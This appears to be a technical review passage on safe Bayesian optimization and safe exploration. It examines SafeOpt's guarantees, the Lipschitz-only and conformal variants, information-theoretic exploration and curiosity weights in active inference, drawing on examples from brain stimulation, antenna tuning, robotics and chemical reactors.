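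*SAFE-OPT* (2024) compared ordinary Bayesian optimization with an algorithm for deep brain stimulation, also called SAFE-OPT. The stimulation could impair rats' spatial memory, and the safety limit differed from rat to rat. The researchers designed the algorithm in a simulation based on one group of rats and then ran it on new ones. It took about as many trials as the ordinary method to find a high amplitude that did not harm memory, and it never chose an amplitude above the animal's limit.

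Researchers have also used safe-set methods in the clinic. Sui and colleagues used StageOpt for spinal cord stimulation. In *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022) tested safe Bayesian optimization on seven people who already had brain electrodes, five with Parkinson's disease and two with essential tremor. The algorithm chose one of four electrode configurations and a voltage of up to 5 volts, in steps of 0.2. A smartwatch measured tremor. Patients rated side effects such as tingling or muscle contractions from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and only a severe side effect counted as unsafe.

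The researchers chose a safe seed of 1 volt on each of the four electrode contacts. They used a version of SafeOpt that has no Lipschitz constant and expands the safe set more aggressively, so they also capped each increase in voltage. The cap depended on the worst side effect seen so far in that configuration.

| Worst side effect so far | Largest increase, single contact | Largest increase, advanced configuration |
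|---|---|---|
| None | 1 V | 1.5 V |
| Mild | 0.5 V | 0 V |
| Moderate or severe | 0 V | 0 V |

The system tried advanced configurations, such as pairs of contacts, only if single contacts did not work well enough. Staff could also switch off the stimulation quickly in an emergency.

The search tested an average of 17.7 settings per patient before it converged, and 15.1 in a group of ten patients whose clinician had set the maximum voltage beforehand. In an earlier group of patients, a search over a regular grid had tested 25.2. Tremor was comparable under the automated settings and the settings that clinicians had found before the study. Of the seven patients in the safe-set group, three preferred the automated setting, one the clinical setting, and three had no preference.

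Sarikhani and colleagues describe the system as safe, but seven patients are too few to establish this for patients in general. If one patient in ten were prone to a severe side effect, there would still be about a 48 percent chance that none of the seven would have it. The researchers also did not test the safe set without the voltage cap, so it is unclear how much protection each provided. Patients had only ten seconds to adjust to each setting before the ten-second tremor tests began, so the model learned only about side effects that appear quickly.

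Without a safe set, a clinician has to protect the patient. Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson’s disease*, used ordinary Bayesian optimization to choose eight stimulation frequencies for each of two patients, while a clinician changed the settings and watched for side effects. The algorithm optimized only for muscle rigidity, and it chose the highest frequency each patient could tolerate, 155 hertz for one and 185 for the other. The patients preferred lower frequencies, between 70 and 110 hertz. An optimizer with this goal tends to choose settings near the limit of what a patient can tolerate, where a mistake about that limit matters most.

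### Antennas and isotope separation

Slow tests give industrial users another reason to limit the number of trials. In a live mobile network, testing one antenna setting can take a day. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) describes a method developed at Ericsson that starts with data from an earlier tuning task. Each search tunes one parameter, either the antenna's tilt or the width of its beam. A setting is unsafe if too few users have an adequate signal.

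Suppose an operator wants to tune the tilt of a new antenna. The algorithm first compares how the new area and older areas respond to changes in beam width. It assumes that areas with similar responses to beam width will also respond similarly to tilt. It copies ten data points on tilt from the most similar area into the new model and treats them as less reliable than new measurements. The search also needs at least one setting known to be safe in the new area.

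Castell Blasco and Bouton tested this on 15 simulated networks. They ran each search for 60 trials and repeated it from ten safe starting points. With data from a similar area, the search reached the best tilt about seven trials sooner than SafeOpt alone, which could save a week in a live network. The benefit for beam width was small. Data from dissimilar areas brought no clear benefit but did not slow the search.

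These comparisons measure speed, not how often the searches broke the coverage limit. In one example, the borrowed data created three separate safe regions. As with other transfers between tasks, whether settings across a gap are safe depends on how similar the areas really are. Castell Blasco and Bouton suggest requiring a minimum similarity, but leave this to future work. They also scaled their data using the true highest and lowest values from the simulator, which an operator would have to estimate.

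In chemical engineering, Stricker and colleagues cite a study in which safe Bayesian optimization tuned an isotope-separation process with about 80 percent fewer constraint violations than an ordinary search. This is a substantial improvement, but some trials still violated the constraints.

### Where safe seeds come from

A safe seed usually comes from someone who already knows a setting that works, even if it works badly. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that robot engineers can often get one from a simulator or from their knowledge of the machine. Berkenkamp's team started its fast circle flights from data on slower ones. Castell Blasco and Bouton suggest that network operators can begin with settings they already use.

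For brain stimulation, a low voltage is a natural starting point because side effects get worse as voltage rises. Sarikhani and colleagues also built this pattern into their model by fitting a curve to each patient's side effects and using it as the model's starting estimate. Their seed only had to be a setting the patient could tolerate, even if it was not a good treatment.

### How typical these cases are

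Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies in which researchers used Bayesian optimization to tune controllers on real hardware. This total covers Bayesian optimization in general, of which safe methods are only one branch. In the quadrotor experiments, as is typical, an engineer chose a familiar type of controller and a sensible range for its parameters, and the algorithm adjusted their values.

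The successful cases show that safe-set methods can work when there are one or two parameters, the response is smooth, measurements are frequent and an expert provides the starting point. They include too few trials to reveal much about rare failures. If each trial had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, there would be about an 86 percent chance of seeing no failures across the first 30 quadrotor flights and the roughly 124 settings tested on the seven patients.

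Pooling results from more studies would help, but Stenger and colleagues found no standard set of test problems for controller tuning. Researchers choose their own machines, safety limits and starting points, so a low number of violations may be due as much to an easy task as to a safe algorithm. Stenger and colleagues have begun to build a shared collection of tuning problems for comparing methods.

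## Whether SafeOpt's guarantee holds in practice

The quadrotor flights used intervals of two standard deviations on either side of the mean, and the pendulum trials used three. Neither used the width that SafeOpt's proof requires, so the guarantee did not cover them. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues wrote that they knew of no implementation of SafeOpt that had used a proven width. They inferred that even the original 2015 experiments had relied on a rule of thumb.

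*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a summary of this audit for control engineers, suggests why. The constants in the original formula are so large that the intervals are useless, and a later improvement is hard to compute. A constant such as 2 avoids both problems, but an operator can't find a good constant by trial and error, because a bad guess could cause the accident that the algorithm is supposed to prevent.

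### Failure rates with a constant width

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the intervals on their own. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and checked whether intervals of two standard deviations contained the whole function. On average, the intervals missed part of the function for 27 percent of the data sets. The readings covered only a quarter of the range they checked, so many of the misses may have been far from any data. A miss also matters for safety only if it leads the algorithm to certify an unsafe setting.

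The researchers then ran SafeOpt itself on 100 functions, 10,000 times each, with 20 trials per run. They set the safety threshold a little below each function's average, so that every function had safe and unsafe regions. The table also includes two other algorithms, explained below. Performance is 0 if the final answer is at the safety threshold and 100 if it is the best value anywhere.

| Method | Runs with an unsafe trial, all functions | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Performance |
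|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8 |
| Proven width, norm limit 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8 |
| Proven width, norm limit 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.5 |
| Proven width, norm limit 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.7 |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.9 |

Fiedler and colleagues emphasise the 28.62 percent, or 2,862 runs out of 10,000, from the worst of the 100 functions. The average was about 4 percent. The worst case is the right test of the guarantee, because SafeOpt's theorem covers every function that meets its assumptions and an operator doesn't know in advance which one the machine has. The average is a better guide to what usually happens with functions of this kind. The functions were synthetic, so neither figure estimates the rate for quadrotors or patients.

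The successful robot trials are therefore evidence that SafeOpt explores carefully, but the theorem doesn't add to that evidence. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that in practice these algorithms produce "cautious" behaviour and do not enforce a hard limit. Stenger and colleagues likewise think constant widths may still be useful for producing such behaviour.

### Real-β-SafeOpt

A usable formula with a proof already existed. It follows from results in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, which machine-learning researchers had rarely used. Fiedler and colleagues put it into SafeOpt and called the result Real-β-SafeOpt. The interval extends on either side of the mean by the standard deviation times

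B + (R / √λ) × √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

B is an upper limit on the RKHS norm, whereas the original formula used a limit on its square. R describes the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the Gaussian process, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. K is the matrix of kernel values for every pair of settings tried so far, and I is the identity matrix. The determinant, det, grows as the readings cover more varied settings, and a computer can calculate it directly from the settings tried.

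In the dial example, suppose the operator somehow knows that the norm is at most 2, and sets δ to 0.05. After the single reading of 1.5 at setting 0, the square root is 3.26 and the multiplier is 5.26. Raising the multiplier from 2 to 5.26 shrinks the certified range of settings from −0.66 to 0.66 down to about −0.26 to 0.26, and the lower limit at setting 0.5 drops from 0.35 to −1.20. The new multiplier is still far below the 300 or more standard deviations of the original formula. After ten readings at any settings, the square root in the new formula is at most 7.2.

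When Fiedler and colleagues gave Real-β-SafeOpt the correct norm, it never ran an unsafe trial, but 30 percent of its runs never started exploring, and its answers were worse on average than those of SafeOpt with a constant width.

### The RKHS norm

The operator must supply B, an upper bound on the unknown function's RKHS norm, before the first trial. Mathematicians can describe this norm in several ways, for example as a kind of energy that is high when a function oscillates rapidly. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed these descriptions and found none that would let an engineer turn ordinary knowledge of a machine into a value for B.

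*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) explains that a finite set of readings generally yields only an underestimate of the norm. If the reading of 1.5 on the dial contained no noise, it would prove that the norm is at least 1.5. But a function could pass through the same point and then dip sharply between two readings, which would make its norm much higher.

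Underestimating B is dangerous. When Fiedler and colleagues set B to 2.5 instead of 10, Real-β-SafeOpt made an unsafe trial in 13.38 percent of runs on the worst function, although they had set the accepted probability of failure to 1 percent. The average rate over all functions was 0.86 percent, which is below that limit only because most of the functions were easier.

The operator can't just choose a very high B either. With B at 20, twice the true norm, more than two thirds of the runs never started exploring. And without a way to relate the norm to a real machine, the operator can't tell whether 20 is cautious or reckless.

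Even if the operator knows the norm, it can make the algorithm overcautious. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) point out that functions tend to change most abruptly in unsafe regions. They give the example of a system that multiplies its state by a constant at each step. With a constant of 0.9999 the state shrinks towards zero, and with 1.0001 it grows without limit. The norm must be large to cover this abrupt change, even though the algorithm works in the region where the function is smooth.

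The kernel also has to be right. Fiedler and colleagues used the correct norm but set the length scale to four times its true value, and unsafe trials returned. According to Stenger and colleagues, Wischnewski and colleagues had already reported in 2019 that badly chosen model settings led to safety violations.

### Safety without the Gaussian process

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm whose safety doesn't depend on the norm or the kernel. They call it Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. After a reading y at setting x, it certifies another setting x′ if

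y − E − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest error that the noise can cause. This is SafeOpt's own test with y − E in place of the lower limit of the interval at x. If E is correct, the true value at x is never below y − E. If the Lipschitz constant L is correct too, every certified setting is certain to be safe, not just safe with high probability.

For example, the machine with eleven settings from earlier had a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a threshold of 0. Without noise, the reading of 3 at setting 0 certified every setting up to 3. If readings can be off by 0.1, the same reading certifies settings only up to 2.

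LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose which certified setting to try next. A poor model can waste trials but can't make them unsafe, so the operator can adjust it during the run. In the experiments, LoSBO used the convenient multiplier of 2 when choosing settings and gave better answers than SafeOpt or Real-β-SafeOpt.

The table shows no unsafe trials, but this is weak evidence that LoSBO is safe in practice, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated the Lipschitz constant from the slopes of the true function, added 10 percent, and knew the limit on the noise. With those inputs, the theorem almost rules out a violation. The experiments do test whether such a simple rule leaves enough room to explore, and on these functions it did.

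LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually finding a nearly optimal setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly on some unusual functions, although they never saw this happen. They also recommend considering a value of E twice the noise limit to avoid false alarms. Otherwise the algorithm may try a setting that is barely safe, and noise may push the reading below the threshold, causing the operator to stop the machine unnecessarily.

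Both SafeOpt and LoSBO normally search a grid of settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. But LoSBO uses each reading to certify as safe a ball of settings around the one tested, and a variant called LoS-GP-UCB searches inside these balls without a grid. Fiedler and colleagues ran it on test functions with up to ten parameters and compared it only with random search.

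### Is a Lipschitz constant easier to know?

Fiedler and colleagues argue that control engineers are used to thinking about how fast a quantity can change. The summary of their audit suggests an engineer could derive the constant from physics or a detailed simulation. Tokmak and colleagues, however, consider the constant about as hard to estimate as the RKHS norm, and Stenger and colleagues call the task "not trivial".

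An incorrect Lipschitz constant is as dangerous as an incorrect norm, as the eleven-setting machine showed. A steep slope anywhere in the search range also raises the constant for the whole range. A function with a sudden jump has no Lipschitz constant, and the quadrotor that crashed showed an abrupt drop in performance. However, people can check whether a Lipschitz constant is plausible. An engineer may have grounds to doubt that a small change in a gain could double a tracking error, but would not know whether an RKHS norm of 10 is plausible.

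*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) describes a test on a real car, an Opel Astra. The researchers took the constants from expert knowledge and simulation. They tuned one controller parameter, then raised one of the constants from 4 to 10 to tune all three parameters together. They recorded no safety violations and improved performance by about 28 percent over the starting point.

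The same test exposed a weakness in the other assumption. Faults in the communication protocol corrupted some readings, and the false values influenced the search. An engineer who sets E from a sensor's accuracy doesn't allow for such errors.

### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers still use the norm but try to estimate it as the search proceeds. *PACSBO* (2024) trains a neural network on artificial functions with known norms, uses it to predict the norm of the real function, and adds a safety factor.

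Tokmak and colleagues instead generate 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far. They calculate the norm of each, discard some of the highest values, and use the highest remaining value as B. A neural network can raise this figure but not lower it. They also calculate separate norms for small boxes around each reading, so that a steep change elsewhere doesn't restrict the search. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for two.

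In simulated control tasks, SafeOpt often ran unsafe trials, such as crashing a lunar lander, when its guess for the norm was small. When the guess was large, it mostly explored too little or stopped early. The new method stayed safe and improved every controller, and it also tuned a real pendulum for 30 trials without a failure. But the new method's guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. With Tokmak and colleagues' settings, the theorem gives a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 percent, that a whole run contains no unsafe trial, and this bound itself holds only with 99 percent confidence.

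The theorem also assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the real function. The operator has to trust that the random functions are representative instead of guessing the norm.

In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) drop the norm. They also generate random functions that fit the readings, and the interval at each setting runs from the lowest of these functions to the highest. An engineer who expects sudden jumps can include functions that have them. This method, too, tuned a real pendulum without a violation, and it relies on the same kind of assumption about where the true function comes from.

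Wenzel and colleagues' method requires less prior knowledge. They fit a function on finer and finer grids and infer its norm from how quickly the fit improves. On test functions of one variable with known norms, using up to 513 points, their estimated upper limits were within about half a percent of the truth, though one was slightly too low. But the method requires noise-free readings across the whole range, all of them safe to take, and an operator who could safely take such readings on a real machine would not need SafeOpt. The requirement is realistic for a function that exists on a computer, such as a slow control program that an engineer wants to replace with a faster approximation.

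### A permitted rate of violations

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, give up the aim of avoiding every violation. The operator chooses a tolerated rate α, and over T trials their algorithm ensures that

number of unsafe trials / T ≤ α

This holds for any safety function, with no limit on its norm or slope, but it requires a safe seed and error-free readings of whether each trial was safe. If the readings are noisy, the algorithm instead keeps the rate below α with a chosen probability, and the operator must know something about how large the noise can be.

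The method is a form of conformal prediction, a family of techniques that set the width of intervals from a record of past errors. The algorithm keeps a running score, which it updates after each trial:

new score = old score + η × (u − r)

Here u is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, r is a permitted rate slightly below α, and η sets how strongly the algorithm reacts. A higher score widens the intervals. At a score of 1 they become infinitely wide, and only the safe seed remains available.

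Suppose the operator allows 10 percent of 100 trials to be unsafe, with η at 1 and a starting score of 0. The formula for r then gives about 0.081. At first the intervals have no width, so the algorithm uses only the model's mean. If the first trial is unsafe, the score rises to 0.92 and the intervals widen to 1.75 standard deviations. If the second is unsafe too, the score passes 1, and the algorithm can use only the seed for the next 11 trials before it explores again. Returning to the seed whenever the score passes 1 keeps the total to at most 10 unsafe trials, however bad the model is.

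SafeOpt's theorem limits the probability of having any unsafe trial, whereas Zhang and colleagues' guarantee limits the rate of unsafe trials. Suppose engineers tune 100 machines with 100 trials each. If SafeOpt's assumptions hold and δ is 1 percent, then on average at most one machine will have any unsafe trial. With a tolerated rate of 1 percent, Zhang and colleagues' guarantee would allow an unsafe trial on every machine. That may be acceptable if a violation means a poor film recommendation, but not if it means a wrecked machine. However, without any assumption about the safety function, an algorithm can't guarantee zero violations and still explore, since any untried setting might be unsafe.

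*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, July 2026) ext, extended this approach to cases where safety means doing no worse than an established treatment. Nobody observes how a patient on the new treatment would have done on the old one, so Avery and colleagues predict this outcome from earlier patients and add a margin based on how wrong such predictions have been.

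For instance, suppose a model predicts that standard care would lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points. The researchers check the model against 99 earlier patients who received standard care and rank its errors from the largest overestimate to the largest underestimate. If the 95th error is an underestimate of 4 points, there is at least a 95 percent chance that standard care would have lowered the patient's pressure by no more than 14 points. With a tolerance of 2 points, the new treatment counts as safe if it lowers the pressure by at least 12. It therefore has to do better than the model's prediction for standard care, unless the tolerance is larger than the margin of error, here 4 points. When the margin is wide or the tolerance small, the algorithm often goes back to standard care.

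Since this upper limit can be wrong, the algorithm targets a lower violation rate than the operator allows. If the operator tolerates violations for 5 percent of patients and the limit fails 1 percent of the time, the algorithm targets about 4 percent. The guarantee also assumes that the earlier patients are comparable to the new ones, or that the researchers can correct for the differences. For example, if the new hospital serves an older population, the researchers can give more weight to the older patients in the earlier group.

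Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reaction and on film ratings, not on patients. The method kept violations below the permitted rate in both tests, while ordinary Bayesian optimization far exceeded that rate. Most of the violations the algorithm counted were false alarms, as expected from its cautious margin.

The calculation counts standard care as safe, so the violation rate among patients who receive something new can exceed the permitted rate. If 50 of 100 patients stay on standard care and the permitted rate is 5 percent, all five violations could fall on the other 50, a rate of 10 percent among them. The rate also counts a slightly worse outcome and a fatal one equally. Avery and colleagues themselves warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

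## Choosing which information to seek

A safety test limits which experiments an agent may run, but usually leaves many to choose from. The simplest rule is to run the permitted experiment whose result is most uncertain. An agent can also look for results that would help it certify new settings as safe, which takes fewer trials when much of its uncertainty is irrelevant to safety. Active inference, an approach from neuroscience, has no safety test, so the agent may go anywhere. The agent weighs the information it expects to gain against the expected drawbacks of getting it.

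### The most uncertain safe point

Engineers often want an accurate model of a machine rather than its best setting. Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, had systems such as combustion engines and gas turbines in mind, where some measurements could do damage. In active learning, an algorithm chooses its own training data. Here a Gaussian process classifier estimates which settings are safe, and the algorithm measures the safe setting with the highest differential entropy. For a bell curve with variance s², this is

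½ × ln( 2πe × s² )

The entropy rises with the variance, so the algorithm picks the safe setting where the model's prediction is most uncertain. On the dial, that was the setting at the edge of the certified region.

Schreiter and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability of failure. In a later dissertation, *Data-efficient and safe learning with Gaussian processes*, Schreiter (2020) derives such a limit "under reasonable assumptions" and separately treats machines whose state is still changing during the measurements.

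The simplest limit of this kind adds up the risks of the individual trials. To keep the total risk over 100 trials below 5 percent, an agent can allow each trial a risk of 0.05 percent, which requires a margin of about 3.3 standard deviations. With a margin of two, a trial at the edge of the safe region has a risk of about 2.3 percent, and 100 independent trials there would have a 90 percent chance of at least one failure. The rule for choosing trials therefore affects the total risk, because an agent that always seeks the most uncertain safe point will spend much of its time at the edge. The calculated total is also only as accurate as the model's probabilities.

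Schreiter and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum, where the algorithm had to explore policies for holding the pole up. Later work turned to engines, which move continuously from one setting to the next, so the whole path has to be safe and not only its end points. Tebbe et al. found a faster way to calculate safety bounds along such paths and validated it on a real engine example (*Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*).

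### Information about safety itself

Measuring the most uncertain point is sensible when the goal is to model the whole machine, but it can waste trials when the goal is to enlarge the safe set. SafeOpt reduces the waste by considering only expanders and potential maximizers, but it still picks the most uncertain of these. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) call uncertainty a proxy and propose a method, ISE, that directly measures how much a reading would reveal about safety.

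Let Ψ(z) be 1 if setting z is safe and 0 if it is not. The information that a reading y at setting x gives about the safety of z is

I( {x, y}; Ψ(z) ) = H[ Ψ(z) ] − average over y of H[ Ψ(z) | x, y ]

The first term on the right is the agent's present doubt about whether z is safe. If p is the probability that z is unsafe, this doubt equals

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It peaks at about 0.69 nats when p is one half and falls to zero when the agent is sure either way. On the dial after one reading, it is about 0.68 nats at setting 2, where the chance of harm was 42 percent, and 0.02 nats at setting 0.5. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain after the reading, averaged over the results the agent might get. ISE looks for the pair of settings, x and z, for which the first term exceeds the second by the most. The agent measures at x, which must lie in the safe set, while z can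 be anywhere.

The average in the second term has no exact formula, so Bottero and colleagues replace the doubt with a close approximation:

ln 2 × exp( −(mean / standard deviation)² / (π ln 2) )

With this substitution, a computer can calculate the information directly from the Gaussian process.

Suppose an agent may measure any of three certified settings, with a safety threshold of 0. Setting A has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and is too far from any uncertified setting to reveal anything about it. Setting B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Its value has a correlation of 0.8 with that of an uncertified neighbour, which has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Setting C and its neighbour have the same means, standard deviations and correlation as B and its neighbour, but the sensor noise variance is 1 at C, compared with 0.01 at A and B.

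| Setting | Standard deviation | Information about the function (nats) | Information about safety (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.31 | less than 0.00001 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

An agent that seeks the most uncertain point measures A, and so does one that seeks the most information about the function. Both would learn whether the value at A is nearer 4 or 6, which makes no difference to what is safe. ISE measures B instead. The table also shows that standard deviation alone can't distinguish B from C, although a reading at C reveals very little.

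ISE eventually measures A too, because z may also lie inside the safe set and ISE will return to A once its small uncertainty is the largest left. Bottero and colleagues prove that if the safe set stops growing, the variance everywhere inside it eventually falls below any level the user chooses. The agent therefore cannot get stuck because it never measured some informative safe setting.

The theorem doesn't establish how far the safe set will grow. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) address this in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They have no Lipschitz constant, so they define the reachable safe set differently, as the settings that an agent could safely reach under every well-behaved function the Gaussian process allows. They prove that ISE eventually certifies the largest region it could safely learn about. They also prove that ISE, combined with a rule that seeks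 information about the best attainable value, learns the best value in that region to any desired precision.

Like SafeOpt, ISE needs an upper bound on the RKHS norm for its safety proof, which Bottero and colleagues acknowledge is hard to estimate. In the 2022 experiments they used a constant width of two standard deviations, which they say guarantees safety for each trial separately but not for the whole run.

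### ISE against StageOpt

In 2022, Bottero and colleagues mainly compared ISE with the exploration stage of StageOpt, which chooses trials as SafeOpt does when it enlarges the safe set. They drew 100 random functions of two variables from a Gaussian process and ran each method for 100 rounds. ISE certified at least as much of the range as the best version of StageOpt. It did about as well as a rule of thumb from Berkenkamp's team that identifies expanders from the Gaussian process without a Lipschitz constant. All the methods had similar rates of safety violations, as expected, because they used the same certification test.

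StageOpt's results depended heavily on its Lipschitz constant. To show why, Bottero and colleagues used the function

f(x) = e⁻ˣ + 0.05

which is safe everywhere but gets ever closer to the threshold of 0 as x increases. On a range that begins at −2, the steepest slope is about 7.4. At x = 3 the value is only 0.10, so with a constant of 7.4 even a perfect reading there certifies nothing more than about 0.014 away. On a coarser grid, no setting near 3 would count as an expander and the search would end. If the constant is too low, almost every setting counts as an expander, and the algorithm spends trials at the high end of the curve, where there was never any danger.

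Results were more modest in two simulated control tasks. On a pendulum with two parameters and a speed limit, ISE eventually certified the entire true safe set. On a cart balancing a pole, with three parameters, ISE and StageOpt both certified the entire true safe set in about the same number of trials.

ISE had its clearest advantage when the noise was uneven. Bottero and colleagues built functions of nine and ten variables with two equally good optima on opposite sides of the seed, and made the measurements noisier on one side. Over 70 runs, ISE found better safe settings than the other methods in the same number of trials. The others did not take the noise into account and stayed close to the seed. ISE has to search for x and z together, so ten parameters require a search over 20 numbers. For these tests, the researchers therefore restricted each search to a randomly chosen line.

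An agent can still waste effort checking the safety of settings that would be useless even if they were safe. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta et al. object that existing methods learn about the safety of every decision, including those irrelevant to the task. Their add-on lets an ordinary, unsafe algorithm suggest a decision and then investigates whether that decision is safe. ITL, which Bottero and colleagues describe as parallel independent work, is more general. It lets the user name one region where the agent may take readings and another that it should learn about.

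### The curiosity weight in active inference

In active inference, an agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, turn this quantity into a practical rule for choosing experiments. The agent maximises

β × I( s; x, y ) − average of h(y)

Here x is the experiment, y its outcome, and s whatever the agent wants to know. I is the expected information gain about s, and h(y) is the agent's estimate of regret, meaning how far y falls short of what the agent wants. The weight β sets how much regret the agent will accept for one nat of information.

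In the derivation, β describes the agent's preferences. Active inference expresses preferences as probabilities, so that the agent treats outcomes it wants as likely ones. Li and colleagues give each outcome a probability proportional to

exp( −h(y) / β )

If two outcomes have regrets of 0 and 1, an agent with β at 0.5 treats the better one as about 7.4 times as probable as the other. With β at 5, the ratio is only 1.2. Making the agent more curious is therefore mathematically the same as weakening its preference for better outcomes.

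For example, an agent running a chemical reactor can repeat the usual recipe, raise the temperature slightly, or switch to a new catalyst. It estimates regret from the yield it expects.

| Next run | Estimated regret | Information gain (nats) | Score, β = 2 | Score, β = 0.5 | Score, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Higher temperature | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
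| New catalyst | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.06 |

### How large the weight should be

The February 2026 paper *Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) gives the first theoretical guarantees for agents of this kind. Both of its main theorems require the weight to satisfy

β ≥ the lowest value, over all experiments, of (average h) / (information gain)

This ensures that, for at least one experiment, the weighted information is at least as large as the estimated regret. In the reactor example, the ratios are 10, 0.5 and 0.25, so the weight must be at least 0.25. Below that level, the agent may keep choosing low-regret runs that give it no information, and the guarantees no longer apply.

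One theorem concerns learning. Suppose the agent is choosing among a list of hypotheses, one of them true. The expected probability that it gives to all the false ones together falls to ε within

T = β × H₀ / (A × ε)

steps. H₀ is the entropy of its initial beliefs, and A measures how much more regret the false hypotheses predict, on average, than the true one. With eight equally likely hypotheses, A at 0.5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 42 steps for a weight of 1 and 208 for a weight of 5. Beyond the minimum, then, extra curiosity makes the guarantee for learning weaker, because the agent can afford more experiments that do little to separate the hypotheses.

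The other theorem limits the total regret over T steps when a Gaussian process models the unknown function. With high probability, the total is at most

β × ρ + (a term that does not depend on β) + ( B₁ + B₂ + … + B_T )

where ρ is the most information that T readings could provide. Each B is the largest possible difference, at that step, between the agent's regret estimate and the true regret. If ρ is 10 nats, raising the weight from 1 to 5 adds 40 to the limit.

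These are worst-case limits, and Li and colleagues say they may be conservative. The experiments follow the same pattern, although each setting had only five runs. The researchers tried weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 6 in a search for the best value of a one-variable function. Among the weights that were large enough, the smaller ones gave the lowest regret. In a simulated power grid with 40 adjustable inputs, they tried 0.1, 1 and 10. The agent's regret levelled off only when the weight was large enough, and raising the weight further made the agent accumulate more regret before levelling off.

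In another experiment, the agent had to keep its sensor readings below a saturation level while taking measurements in a simulated chemical plume. Its task was to locate the source, estimate the wind or work out which of several sources were active. The regret was the probability of exceeding the saturation level, so it could never be more than 1. With a weight of 5, the agent would accept being certain to exceed that level in exchange for an extra 0.2 nats of information. The agent needed a larger weight when the readings revealed less about the quantity of interest, but too large a weight made its estimates worse. Li and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate weight and raising it only while this reduces the error.

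*Pragmatic Curiosity* automates the adjustment. The weight starts from a typical ratio of estimated regret to information gain among the available experiments, and shrinks as the agent becomes less uncertain. The researchers ran this schedule 20 times on each of three plume-monitoring tasks, in which the agent had to make a decision such as where to send a response team. The schedule had the lowest expected loss in two tasks. In the third, an agent that considered only the decision had a lower expected loss, but the schedule had the lowest actual loss.

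The factor for remaining uncertainty is highest at the start, which is awkward for safety because the agent then has the least evidence about danger. With the median as the typical ratio, the reactor agent would start with a weight of 0.5.

### A danger missing from the regret estimate

Now suppose the new catalyst can rupture the reactor, a loss of 100 on the same scale. The agent's regret estimate covers only yield, so the table doesn't change. The agent still raises the temperature at a weight of 2 and switches to the new catalyst at weights of 0.5 and 0.1.

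Lowering the weight reduces the information the agent seeks from 0.60 nats to 0.40, but it does so by moving the agent from the temperature test to the catalyst. A lower weight makes the agent more sensitive to the costs it knows about, and it knows the cost of the temperature test but not the real cost of the catalyst. No positive weight makes the agent prefer the usual recipe to the catalyst, because both have the same estimated regret and the catalyst offers more information. A high weight only delays the accident. At a weight of 2, the agent switches to the catalyst as soon as further temperature tests offer less than 0.50 nats.

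The theorems don't help, since an unmodelled loss of about 100 makes B about 100 at every step. Over 50 runs this adds 5,000 to the limit on total regret, so the limit still holds but is too high to be useful. Li and colleagues warn users not to treat the guarantees as a general assurance of safety.

A confined agent would need evidence that the catalyst is safe before using it. If its safety measure were the reactor's pressure margin, an unfamiliar catalyst would fail the test for lack of data, as every dial setting did before the first reading. The weighted agent has no such requirement and treats a missing penalty as zero.

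This protection also depends on someone thinking of the harm and finding a way to measure it. If the safety measure were temperature instead of pressure, the agent would still avoid the catalyst at first, for lack of temperature data. As evidence accumulated, it might certify the catalyst as safe and rupture the reactor. The quadrotor crashed for much the same reason when Berkenkamp and colleagues limited only its tracking performance.

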